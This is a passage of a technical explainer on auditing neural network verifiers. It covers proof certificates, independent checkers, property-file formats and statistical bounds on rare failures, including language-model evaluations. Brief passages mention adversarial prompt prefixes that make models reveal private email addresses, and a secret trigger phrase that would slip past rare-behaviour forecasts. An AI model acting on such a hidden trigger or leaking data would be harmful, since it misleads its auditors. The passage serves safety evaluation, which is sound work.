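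Faults are harder to notice in larger networks because fewer tools reach a verdict, so another tool is less likely to contradict a false proof. Larger networks may also cause new faults, for example when a solver runs out of memory and the verifier misreads its final message. The planted tests provide little evidence about these effects because Zhou and colleagues deliberately used small inputs and synthetic data. They did so because verifiers would time out on larger cases or fail to support them, and a tool that never reaches a verdict cannot reveal a fault.

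An auditor who relies on a proof for an unusual network can make new test cases that match it. Zhou and colleagues suggest training additional networks with planted counterexamples whenever a verifier gains support for a new design. These should use the same layer types, settings and number of classes as the network under audit, and be small enough for the verifier to finish. Robust cases are also needed to show whether the verifier can prove anything on that design. If a test exposes a false proof, a program such as DelBugV can shrink the network to the smallest part that still triggers the error. If the audited network is too large for such tests, the auditor can instead check the individual proof, provided the verifier records the steps of the proof in a form that a separate program can check.

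## Proof certificates and independent checking

An auditor can check a "violated" verdict by running the network once on the counterexample. A "verified" verdict covers every case in the verifier's search, so checking it requires a proof for each case. A proof certificate records these proofs so that a much simpler program, the checker, can confirm them without repeating the search.

Certificates can be very large. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so there is always a short proof when one does. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that if there were also always a short proof when none exists, NP would equal coNP, and whether it does is a major open question. The size also depends on the search, because the certificate needs an entry for every final case. In the earlier example with 103 pairs of ReLUs,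 the certificate would take about 400 petabytes, even with the better choice of splits and only eight bytes per case.

### A certificate for two ReLUs

Isac and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

$$b_1=x_1-x_2,\quad f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1),\quad b_2=-2f_1,\quad f_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b_2),\quad y=f_2$$

The input region is $2\le x_1\le 3$ and $-1\le x_2\le 1$, and the property is that $y$ never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The certificate has to show that no input in the region produces such an output. It splits the problem into three cases:

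| Case | Added conditions | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off | $b_1\le 0$, $f_1=0$ | $b_1=x_1-x_2$ is at least 1 |
| First on, second off | $f_1=b_1$, $f_2=0$ | $y=f_2$ has to be at least 0.25 |
| Both on | $f_1=b_1$, $f_2=b_2$, $b_1\ge 0$, $b_2\ge 0$ | Worked out below |

When both ReLUs are on, the whole problem is linear and has five equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_1-x_2-b_1&=0\\
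-2f_1-b_2&=0\\
f_2-y&=0\\
b_1-f_1&=0\\
b_2-f_2&=0
\end{aligned}$$

For this case the certificate stores one multiplier per equation: −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0. Multiplying each equation by its number and adding the results cancels $b_1$ and $f_1$:

$$-2x_1+2x_2-b_2=0$$

But $x_1$ is at least 2, $x_2$ is at most 1 and $b_2$ is at least 0, so the left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. It can never be zero, which rules out this case.

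Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. Finding them requires a linear-programming solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Marabou's solver adds multiples of equations to one another, so it can obtain the multipliers by recording these steps.

If the checker calculates exactly, errors in the multipliers cannot create a false proof, because any multipliers produce a valid equation. If the first multiplier were −1.99 instead of −2, the left-hand side would be at most −1.99 and the proof would still work. A large enough error would make the check fail.

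Marabou also derives tighter bounds that do not follow from linear equations alone. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The certificate records each such step as a lemma, with the rule used and the multipliers that prove the starting bound.

The checker first confirms that the root of the case tree matches the original query. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the "on" and "off" cases of a ReLU in the network. It then checks the lemmas and multipliers. If a verifier skipped a case, its tree would be missing a branch and the checker would reject it.

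### Proofs from Marabou

Isac and colleagues tested proof production on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou returned "verified" for 113 of them, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million final cases. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, which came from 16 proofs. The team gave the 77 cases to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver, which proved each one in under 20 seconds. The verdicts were therefore right, although some of the recorded proofs were faulty.

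Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the queries. But the team switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably leaves out the extra solving time caused by running without them. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) confirms that proof production still worked with only some of the tool's features.

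Memory is a bigger problem. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shortened the proofs by removing lemmas that the final contradictions did not need. Some lemmas are unnecessary because the contradiction holds even with a looser bound. In the example above, suppose the bound $x_2\le 1$ came from a lemma and the original bound was 1.5. Without the lemma, the left-hand side would still be at most −1, so the certificate could omit the lemma.

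The table shows averages before and after this reduction. A proof step is a final case or a lemma. The size column gives the number of ReLUs and similar nonlinear units.

| Benchmark | Units per network | Proof steps | Solving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 s | 66 → 8 s |
| Controllers (cersyve) | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 s | 14 → 3 s |
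| Digit classifier (CORA) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 s | 1,633 → 266 s |
| Wine types | 112 | 55,343 → 34,853 | 61 → 60 s | 2.7 → 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 s | 0.32 → 0.11 s |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 s | 5.9 → 1.0 s |

On the digit classifier, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them. Each step in these proofs has a multiplier for each of about 3,500 equations. At eight bytes per multiplier, an average proof would take up about 1.4 gigabytes before reduction, unless the program leaves out multipliers that are zero.

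Without the reduction, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. Removing only the lemmas that no later step used eliminated these failures and raised the number of proofs from 82 to 107, but 29 queries then reached the five-hour time limit. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance without producing certificates, taking at most two minutes per instance.

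The loss of coverage is also large on the small safeNLP networks. Marabou produced at most 219 proofs, while α,β-CROWN verified 433 of the same 1,080 instances in the competition. Marabou had up to two and a half hours per query but only one processor and 2 gigabytes of memory, so the gap can't be attributed to producing certificates alone.

The largest network in the study, the digit classifier, has about 575,000 parameters, less than 1/200 as many as VGG16. The team split each of its queries into nine, one for each wrong class, to make them manageable. Marabou proved at most 122 of the resulting 189 queries. Four of the six benchmarks come from the competition, and the team says these are the only competition benchmarks on which proof-producing Marabou "reasonably scales".

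### Checking the checker

A fault in the checker could cause it to accept an invalid proof. Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can have bugs and rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents another checker, Imarabou, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic.

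The team used Imandra to prove three facts:

- If a final case passes the multiplier check, it has no solution.
- The two branches of a ReLU split cover every possibility.
- Each of the eight lemma rules for ReLUs is valid.

They did not prove that these facts together imply that no counterexample exists whenever the program accepts a complete tree, and left that theorem for future work.

Both checkers accepted all 90 proofs in a robot-navigation test, but the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and Imarabou about 106 seconds. If the same ratio held for the digit classifier, Imarabou would take more than six days to check one shortened proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make Imarabou easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

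A detailed certificate allows a simpler checker, as in checkers for logic puzzles such as 3-SAT. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes LRAT, a proof format that lists the earlier clauses needed to justify each step. The checker doesn't have to search for these clauses, so the program can be small enough to verify. Farkas multipliers likewise spare the checker a search when a proof involves linear equations.

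### Certificates for other methods

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a format that can certify a bound directly. Suppose a case has linear constraints $Ax\le b$, and the verifier claims that $g^\top x\le\beta$. The certificate is a list of multipliers $\lambda$, and the checker confirms that

$$\lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda^\top A=g^\top,\qquad \lambda^\top b\le\beta$$

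The checker uses exact fractions. The middle condition is an equation, so even a tiny rounding error in $\lambda$ can make the check fail. A verifier that uses floating point may therefore have to correct its multipliers first.

The fastest competition tools rely on CROWN-style linear bounds. The 2025 work on shorter proofs leaves support for these methods to future work, because a certificate would also have to justify the linear bounds that replace each nonlinear function. The proof-producing version of Marabou handles piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, but not the softmax in a vision transformer. Certificates are therefore unavailable for some of the architectures on which testers have found false proofs.

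### Proving the bounding rules once

Researchers can also prove that a bounding rule is valid for every network, so individual runs need no proof of that rule. For example, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with the line $\alpha z$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. This line is at most $z$ when $z$ is positive and at most 0 otherwise, so it never exceeds the ReLU, whatever the input range or network size. A faulty rule that allowed $\alpha=1.2$ would fail at $z=1$, where the lower bound would be 1.2 but the ReLU returns 1.

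*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language for writing a verifier's rules and a program that checks them automatically. A method that takes thousands of lines in existing libraries takes tens in ConstraintFlow. The check takes a few minutes and covers any network design up to a chosen size. Its follow-up, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), introduces ProveSound, which proves rules sound for any number of layers with millions of parameters each and can also find errors in the rules.

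This approach scales much better than certificates because the proof does not grow with the search. But the proof covers only the rule as written in ConstraintFlow. It does not cover a separate implementation of the same rule, such as a hand-optimised GPU program, or the parts of a verifier that split cases, combine results or read the model file. For example, a correct rule for averages would not have prevented the auto_LiRPA fault, because the library averaged the wrong pixels.

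### What a checked proof still takes for granted

Even after a checker accepts a certificate, the auditor still relies on several things:

- **The checker.** Its code, compiler and arithmetic have to be correct.
- **The starting equations.** In the 2022 version, Marabou simplifies the query before it starts recording the proof. If this step wrongly removes a possible input, the certificate may correctly prove the wrong problem.
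- **The model file.** It has to contain the same network as the deployed system, and the program that turns it into equations has to read it correctly.
- **The property file.** It has to express what the engineer meant.
- **The deployed arithmetic.** Marabou's certificates assume a network that calculates with exact real numbers, so rounding in the running system can still break the property.

An auditor can reduce the second and third risks by writing a separate program that builds the equations directly from the model file and compares them with the root of the certificate.

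### VNN-LIB 2.0

Property files have been another source of uncertainty. The competition's older format, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no precise grammar or mathematical definition, and tools adopted incompatible versions of it. It also had no way to specify whether a property concerned real numbers or a particular floating-point format. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) defined a replacement in *VNN-LIB 2.0* and checked its definitions for consistency in Agda, a theorem prover.

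In the new format, every input and output has a number type. With the type `float32`, the query is about the network as it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. With the type `real`, the person writing the query explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as an exact function, and accepts that the result may not hold for the running network. A query cannot mix `real` with other types. Declaring the type makes the assumption visible but does not remove rounding errors.

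VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets a query refer to several networks, or to the same network more than once. With the old format, engineers had to merge the networks into one file first, so they verified a different file from the ones they deployed.

The new VNN-LIB 2.0 standard relies on the ONNX format to define what a network file means, but ONNX has no formal mathematical definition. A working group began writing one for part of ONNX in 2024, but had announced no release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues recommend recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions used for each verification. An auditor should also record which model file the verifier received, because a VNN-LIB 2.0 query does not specify it. A standard format for proof certificates is still only a proposal.

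A file in a precise format can still state the wrong property. Suppose an engineer wants to verify that class 0 always scores higher than class 1. The file describes counterexamples, so its condition should be $Y_0\le Y_1$. If the engineer writes $Y_0\ge Y_1$ by mistake, a "verified" result proves that class 1 always scores higher. To catch this, the auditor can run a few inputs with known outcomes through the network and check that the condition holds only for those that should count as counterexamples.

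### Running a second verifier

An auditor can also run several verifiers on the same property and investigate any disagreement. This requires no certificates and works with the fastest tools. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN's counterexamples contradicted 30 false proofs from NeuralSAT and CORA on networks with planted counterexamples.

The table compares how the two approaches handle different faults. The last column assumes that a fault has produced a false proof and that the second verifier can find a counterexample if one exists under its own interpretation of the problem.

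| Fault | Certificate with an exact checker | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding inside the first verifier | Caught | Caught |
| A skipped case | Caught | Caught |
| A misread layer | Caught only if the checker builds the equations separately | Caught unless both tools misread it |
| A mishandled "or" between wrong classes | Caught if the checker requires a proof for every class | Caught unless both tools make the same mistake |
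| The wrong property in the file | Missed | Missed |
| Rounding in the deployed network | Missed if the proof assumes real numbers | Missed if both tools assume real numbers |

The assumption behind the last column often fails on hard problems, because the second verifier may time out and its attacks may miss the counterexample. Certificates avoid this weakness because the checker examines the proof itself. The checker can also reject a faulty proof of a true property, as it did for some of the ACAS Xu queries.

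A second "verified" verdict is weaker evidence when the two tools share code, so the auditor should list the libraries, solvers and file readers that each tool uses and choose the pair with the least in common. There can be few pairs to choose from. On the 2025 vision transformers, NeuralSAT's proofs add little to α,β-CROWN's because the two tools share a bounding library. PyRAT produced 83 proofs and α,β-CROWN produced 125, so at least 42 of α,β-CROWN's proofs have no support from a tool with a different bounding library.

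## Statistical bounds on missed cases

An auditor who has neither a proof certificate nor a second, independent proof can still use tests with known answers to put an upper bound on the rate of unnoticed failures. The bound holds at a stated level of confidence and cannot rule out the existence of a counterexample.

### The limit after a run of clean tests

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of its inputs, and a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from the same source. The chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

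$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996.

| Clean tests | 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

If some tests fail, the Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed. One failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

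The 95% confidence level applies to a single run of the test. A developer who changes the system after each failed run and tests it again gets several chances to pass by luck. If ten successive versions each fail on 0.1% of inputs, the chance that at least one of them passes 3,000 tests is 40%.

### Inputs that shift or that an adversary chooses

The limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs from the source that the tester sampled. If no input is more than $w$ times as frequent in use as in testing, the failing inputs together are also at most $w$ times as frequent, so the limit becomes $w$ times as large. After 3,000 tests without a failure, $w=10$ raises the limit from 0.1% to 1%.

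The value of $w$ is hard to know. If night photographs make up one in 10,000 test images and one in ten images in use, $w$ is at least 1,000 and the limit rises to 100%. The 3,000 tests would have had a 74% chance of including no night photographs.

No such $w$ exists against an adversary, because the adversary can find one failing input and submit it every time. A sound proof over a box avoids this problem because it covers every input in the box, however likely it is. An audit can combine sampling with proofs by choosing images at random and running a verifier on the box around each. The sample then has to represent only the images, and the proofs cover any input an adversary might choose inside the boxes.

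### Correcting the audit for false proofs

In the first section's audit of 1,000 boxes, the verifier marked 600 as verified, 150 as violated and 250 as undecided. If the verifier is sound, at most 40% of the boxes are violated. If it is unsound, the share could be higher.

Let $v$ be the share of all boxes that are violated, and $f$ the share that are violated but carry a "verified" verdict. Suppose the verifier passes at most a share $s$ of truly violated cases. Then

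$$f\le s\,v,\qquad v\le 0.4+f$$

The second inequality holds because every violated box is either among the 400 without a proof or among the false proofs. Combining the two gives

$$f\le\frac{0.4\,s}{1-s},\qquad v\le\frac{0.4}{1-s}$$

The auditor can get the required value for $s$ by testing the verifier on planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues provide 206 such cases that resist attack. If a verifier gives no false proof on 206 independent cases, $s$ is at most about 1.44% at 95% confidence. Then $f$ is at most 0.59%, or about six boxes in the sample, and the violated share is at most 40.6%.

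The auditor can set a slightly tighter limit on $f$ if an attack found all 150 counterexamples before the proof stage began. The planted cases measure how often the verifier passes violations that attacks miss, so $s$ applies only to the remaining violated boxes. The limit becomes $0.25s/(1-s)$, or about four boxes.

The sample of 1,000 boxes adds uncertainty. To reach 95% confidence overall, the auditor can calculate each of the two limits at 97.5%. The share of boxes without a proof could then be as high as 43.1% in the whole population, and $s$ as high as 1.8%, which gives a violated share of up to 43.9%. Most of the increase over 40% comes from sampling the boxes.

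### Violated cases that pass and passed cases that are violated

The share $s$ is the chance that a violated case gets a "verified" verdict. A user who gets a "verified" verdict instead wants to know the chance that the case is violated, which also depends on how common violations are.

The share of a verifier's proofs that are false depends on how many cases in the batch are violations, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a verifier wrongly proves 2% of violated cases and correctly proves 90% of robust ones. In a batch of 1,000 cases with 100 violations, it gives 2 false proofs and 810 true ones, so about 0.25% of its proofs are false. If 950 of the 1,000 cases are violations, it gives 19 false proofs and 45 true ones, so about 30% are false.

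Under the exact rule, SobolBox was credited with 795 "verified" verdicts on safeNLP in the 2025 competition, but 382 of them became errors under the small tolerance. That is 48% of the credited verdicts but 59% of the 647 instances with known counterexamples, so $s$ is at least 59% on this benchmark.

On the computer-systems benchmark, by contrast, Kaulen and colleagues list 107 "verified" verdicts from SobolBox and no errors. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances there, so if its proofs are right, there were no violated cases for SobolBox to wrongly verify. An absence of errors on such a benchmark provides no information about $s$. If an auditor used a tool with $s=59\%$ for the 600 "verified" verdicts above, the limit on the violated share would be about 98%.

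The rate also depends on the time limit, because a verifier that times out on every planted case has $s=0$ in the test even if it is faulty.

### Why 206 cases are not 206 independent tests

The calculation with 206 cases assumes that errors in different cases are independent, but a fault in the code for one operator tends to affect every case that uses the operator with the same setting.

The 206 planted cases come from at most 25 networks and nine designs. The table shows how the limits change if cases within a network, or within a design, always succeed or fail together.

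| What succeeds or fails together | Independent tests | Limit on $s$ | Limit on the violated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 206 | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| All cases in a network | 25 | 11.3% | 45.1% |
| All cases with one design | 9 | 28.3% | 55.8% |

Even the bound in the last row is optimistic for a new kind of network, because the nine designs were not a random sample of the designs engineers use. The statistics give no bound for an operator that the tests left out.

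An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate on one operator. With splitting on units, α,β-CROWN gave 10 false proofs in 206 cases (4.9%), but all 10 were among the 20 cases with average pooling, a rate of 50%. A tester who had left out average pooling would have seen no false proofs in the other 186 cases and calculated an upper bound of 1.6%.

When a fault affects every case with a particular setting, testing many different settings matters more than repeating tests. One test with the affected setting exposes the fault if the verifier finishes, whereas even a thousand tests with other settings would miss it. Faults that appear only sometimes need a few repeated tests. The mishandled "or" described in an earlier section gives a false proof in 75% of cases with five classes, one of which can overtake the correct one. Two independent tests would expose it with 94% probability, if no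 attack found the counterexample first. An auditor should therefore list the operators, settings and property types in the audited network, test each of them, and then test the combinations that occur together.

Sampling can also check the verifier's intermediate calculations. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the verifier ACT runs sampled inputs through the network and checks whether the results lie inside the bounds ACT computed. In the earlier average-pooling example, the true and computed ranges do not overlap, so any input from the box exposes the error. The check does not need a counterexample to the property, so it can reveal verifier faults even on robust networks. It usually misses a bound that is wrong only for rare inputs.

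### Randomized smoothing

Random sampling can give a guarantee against an adversary if the randomness is part of the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing one, $f$. For an input $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to return for a copy of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value.

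If the most likely class has a probability of at least $p_A$, and $p_A$ is above one half, then $g$ returns the same class for every input within a straight-line distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p_A$. With $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is 0.32 when $p_A=0.9$ and 0.58 when $p_A=0.99$.

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The original and shifted clouds still overlap, so the class probabilities can change only by a limited amount. They change most when the class boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift, and the formula gives the exact radius for that case.

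The certifier cannot calculate $p_A$ directly for a large network, so it runs $f$ on many noisy copies of the image and uses the Clopper-Pearson confidence limit on $p_A$. The certifier's program draws the noise, so the samples are independent even if an adversary chooses the image.

The method treats $f$ as a black box, so it can handle networks far too large for branch and bound. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against any change within a ball of radius 0.5 in straight-line distance. For images with 150,528 values, the largest box that fits inside this ball has a radius of $0.5/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.0013$, about a third of one step on the usual brightness scale.

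The radius also grows slowly with the number of samples. If the network assigns 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, the certificate at 99.9% confidence has a radius of $3.8\sigma$. A million copies raise it only to $4.3\sigma$. Increasing $\sigma$ allows a larger radius, but the added noise makes images harder to classify.

At 99.9% confidence per image, 10,000 attempts could produce up to ten false certificates on average. A more serious risk is that a reader applies a certificate to $f$. The certificate covers only $g$, and $f$ may have a counterexample much closer to the image. An operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy $g$, which needs many runs of $f$ for each prediction.

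### Sampling failures that are too rare to meet

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) defines a probability distribution over the input region and estimates the probability that a random input violates the property. Ordinary sampling needs billions of tests to measure a failure rate near one in a billion, so the paper uses multilevel splitting, which approaches the failure in stages.

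For a margin $m(x)$ and falling thresholds $t_1>t_2>\dots>t_K=0$, the failure probability is a product:

$$\Pr[m\le 0]=\Pr[m\le t_1]\times\Pr[m\le t_2\mid m\le t_1]\times\dots\times\Pr[m\le 0\mid m\le t_{K-1}]$$

The method draws a set of inputs and sets the first threshold so that, for example, the lowest tenth of the margins fall below it. It copies the inputs below the threshold and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes the margin back above the threshold. It then sets the next threshold in the same way and continues until the threshold reaches zero.

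If ten stages each have probability 0.1, the product is $10^{-10}$. With 1,000 independent inputs per stage, the relative error is roughly 30%. Ordinary sampling would need about 110 billion inputs for the same precision. The actual reduction in computation is smaller, because the method needs many random moves to make the copied inputs nearly independent.

Webb and colleagues report that the approach reproduced the results of formal verification on benchmark problems and worked on larger networks. When a property fails, a verifier returns one counterexample, while the estimate shows whether the network fails on 10% of the region or a billionth of it.

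The method assumes that the random moves can reach the failures. If the margin falls steadily towards a counterexample, the thresholds lead the samples there. A planted counterexample in a thin region may have no such path, and the samples may collect in another low area where the margin never reaches zero. An estimate near zero is therefore weaker evidence than a series of independent tests with no failures, which gives a valid bound whatever the shape of the margin.

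### Estimates for language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) estimate how often a small transformer ranks a particular token as the most likely next one, given inputs from a formally defined distribution. The true probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. If that many random samples never produced this outcome, the 95% upper bound on its probability would be about $4.6\times10^{-5}$, which is above the whole range of true probabilities.

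One of their approaches is importance sampling. It draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{rare output}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{rare output}\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

If inputs are sampled from a distribution $q$ that makes every failing input 1,000 times as likely, each failure found counts as one thousandth of a failure. The resulting estimate of the failure rate is correct on average as long as $q$ can produce every failing input. In practice, a search that misses one kind of failure will usually give an estimate that is too low.

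Their other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of the distribution lies in the region that would produce the rare output. This can give a positive estimate without finding any failures, but it depends on the fitted distribution being accurate far outside the data. In their tests, importance sampling performed better than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. The models had one to four layers, so the ranking may not hold for large ones.

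Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of test queries to the much larger number a model receives in use. For each query, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model produces a specified harmful output and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. They then look at the highest scores. Extreme-value theory suggests that the maximum score should rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

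Suppose the highest probability is $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability among a million has $-\ln p=9.2/1.5^3=2.7$, so $p$ is about 6.5%. The forecast is sensitive to the fitted factor, since 1.4 would give 3.5% and 1.6 would give 10.5%.

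Jones and colleagues found that forecasts based on the highest-scoring test queries could predict harmful behaviour over up to a thousandfold increase in queries. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the tail of that distribution keeps the same shape. If a secret trigger phrase appears in none of the test queries, it would not affect the highest scores, and the forecast would miss the behaviour it triggers.

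Researchers can make a similar extrapolation from verified images to unverified ones. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete verifiers and a form of binary search to estimate the largest radius at which each image is still robust. For 11 of 12 fully connected MNIST networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. The radii did not differ significantly between training and test images.

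A fitted curve of this kind gives an estimate for any radius. If the median radius is 0.02 and the logarithm of the radius has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 0.28% of images have a radius below 0.005. But the data may provide little evidence about such a small share. Bosman and colleagues used a type of Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. With 100 images, the standard form of that test rejects the fit only if the observed and fitted shares of images below some radius differ by at least about 14 percentage points.

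The log-normal pattern also failed on most of the adversarially trained networks. On some CIFAR and traffic-sign networks, slow verification limited the precision of the radii. An auditor therefore cannot assume a log-normal curve for the networks where extrapolation would save the most work.

### Certifying language model systems

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining a distribution of prompts and calculating bounds on how often a model responds acceptably. The programmer stores parts of possible situations in a graph. Each run draws a random part of the graph, turns it into a prompt and passes the model's response to a judge, which may be a simple rule or another model.

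One Lumos program tests conversations with three harmful questions. It picks the first question at random from a graph that links similar questions, then moves at random to a neighbouring question twice, never repeating one. The run counts as safe only if a judge accepts all three responses. Lumos repeats this a fixed number of times and uses the Clopper-Pearson method to compute a confidence interval for the probability that a run is safe.

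Each run must be independent of the others and follow the same distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that the judge and other outside tools keep no memory between runs and do not change during the test. Turns within one conversation may depend on each other, because the whole conversation counts as a single sample.

They used the language to test two models that answer questions about images from a driving simulator. The table gives 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer, and the stated sample size is 200 per test.

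| Task | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

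Chaudhary and colleagues emphasise Qwen2-VL's 3–10% in the rain and describe it as a critical safety risk. But the correct answer to the right-turn question was always "yes", so the errors were refusals to make a possible turn. Llava's errors on the stopping question are more worrying, since in one case it advised driving on towards a barrier. The interval for that task combines missed barriers with unnecessary stops, so it does not limit the dangerous error on its own. (The sample size is also slightly uncertain, because the reported accuracy of 83.2% for Qwen2-VL's right turns in clear weather is impossible with exactly 200 answers.)

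The intervals apply to the simulator's scenes and to the probabilities the programmer chose. They also depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses at most a share $s$ of bad responses, the true rate is at most the judged rate divided by $1-s$. For example, if the judge misses 20% of bad responses, an upper limit of 1% on the judged rate becomes an upper limit of 1.25% on the true rate.

A second experiment combined sampling with exact bounds. For each prompt, a program called Beaver computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model will not reveal a private email address, taking all its possible responses into account. Lumos drew 50 prompts with random adversarial prefixes for each of ten tests and used a Bernstein bound, which suits numbers between 0 and 1, to extend the results to the whole prompt distribution. The intervals for the probability of not revealing an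 address averaged 39–90% for Llama-3.2 and 52–76% for Qwen-3. So on average, Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing one.

With one sampled response per prompt, the interval was 94–99% for both models. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's default setting for choosing words, which makes some responses much less likely. The higher figures may be right for that setting, but they do not apply if a user changes it. Beaver works only for rules that, once broken, stay broken however the response continues, such as a rule against revealing an address.

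Exact calculations about a single prompt can also leave out responses. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build a tree of possible continuations and calculate the exact probability of reaching, for example, biased text. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until the tokens' total probability reaches a threshold or the number of tokens reaches a maximum. They assign the probability of all other tokens to an end point that the program does not explore.

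With a threshold of 0.9 and ten generated tokens, the explored tree may contain only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the probability, or less if the limit on candidate tokens per step is reached before the threshold. A result of zero means that the model produces no biased text within the tree, but 65% of its responses may lie outside it. Adding the unexplored probability to the result gives an upper bound on the full model's probability of producing biased text.

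### Sampling results reported as proofs

SobolBox runs the network on a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers the input region more evenly than random points do. It then uses a local optimiser to search for even lower and higher outputs. If the resulting output range satisfies the property, SobolBox reports "verified", although its developer calls this answer unsound.

The output range contains only outputs that SobolBox has found, so it can be narrower than the true range. A result that the property holds therefore means only that the search found no counterexample. Spacing the sample points evenly does not help much when there are many inputs. The safeNLP instances have 30 inputs, so splitting the range of each in half produces more than a billion smaller boxes, and SobolBox would need at least one point in each to cover them all.

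NNV's conformal prediction does provide a guarantee, though only a probabilistic one. In its simplest form, the method predicts a range for the output, runs the network on $n$ random inputs from the region, and widens the range until it contains all $n$ results. A further random input then gives a result outside the range with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 999 inputs, if the widened range satisfies the property, a random input from the region violates it with a probability of at most 0.1%, averaged over the possible sets of 999 inputs. An adversary can still choose an input from the remaining 0.1%. A counterexample region that spans a tenth of the box's width in each of ten dimensions fills only $10^{-10}$ of the box's volume, so the guarantee can hold even when such a region exists.

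On the 2025 object-detection benchmark, NNV came first, reporting 71 of 72 instances as "verified". α,β-CROWN verified 61, so at least ten of NNV's verdicts had no supporting proof from α,β-CROWN. No other tool produced a counterexample. The results do not show whether NNV reached its verdicts through its proof methods or through conformal prediction.

Both tools competed again in 2026, when NNV placed fifth and SobolBox twelfth of 13. The scoring rules still had a single category for properties that hold. A separate verdict for sampling results would remove the ambiguity, particularly if it included the number of samples, the distribution they came from and the confidence level. Readers could then calculate how many failures the result still allows.

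## What the limits mean for certifying large models as safe

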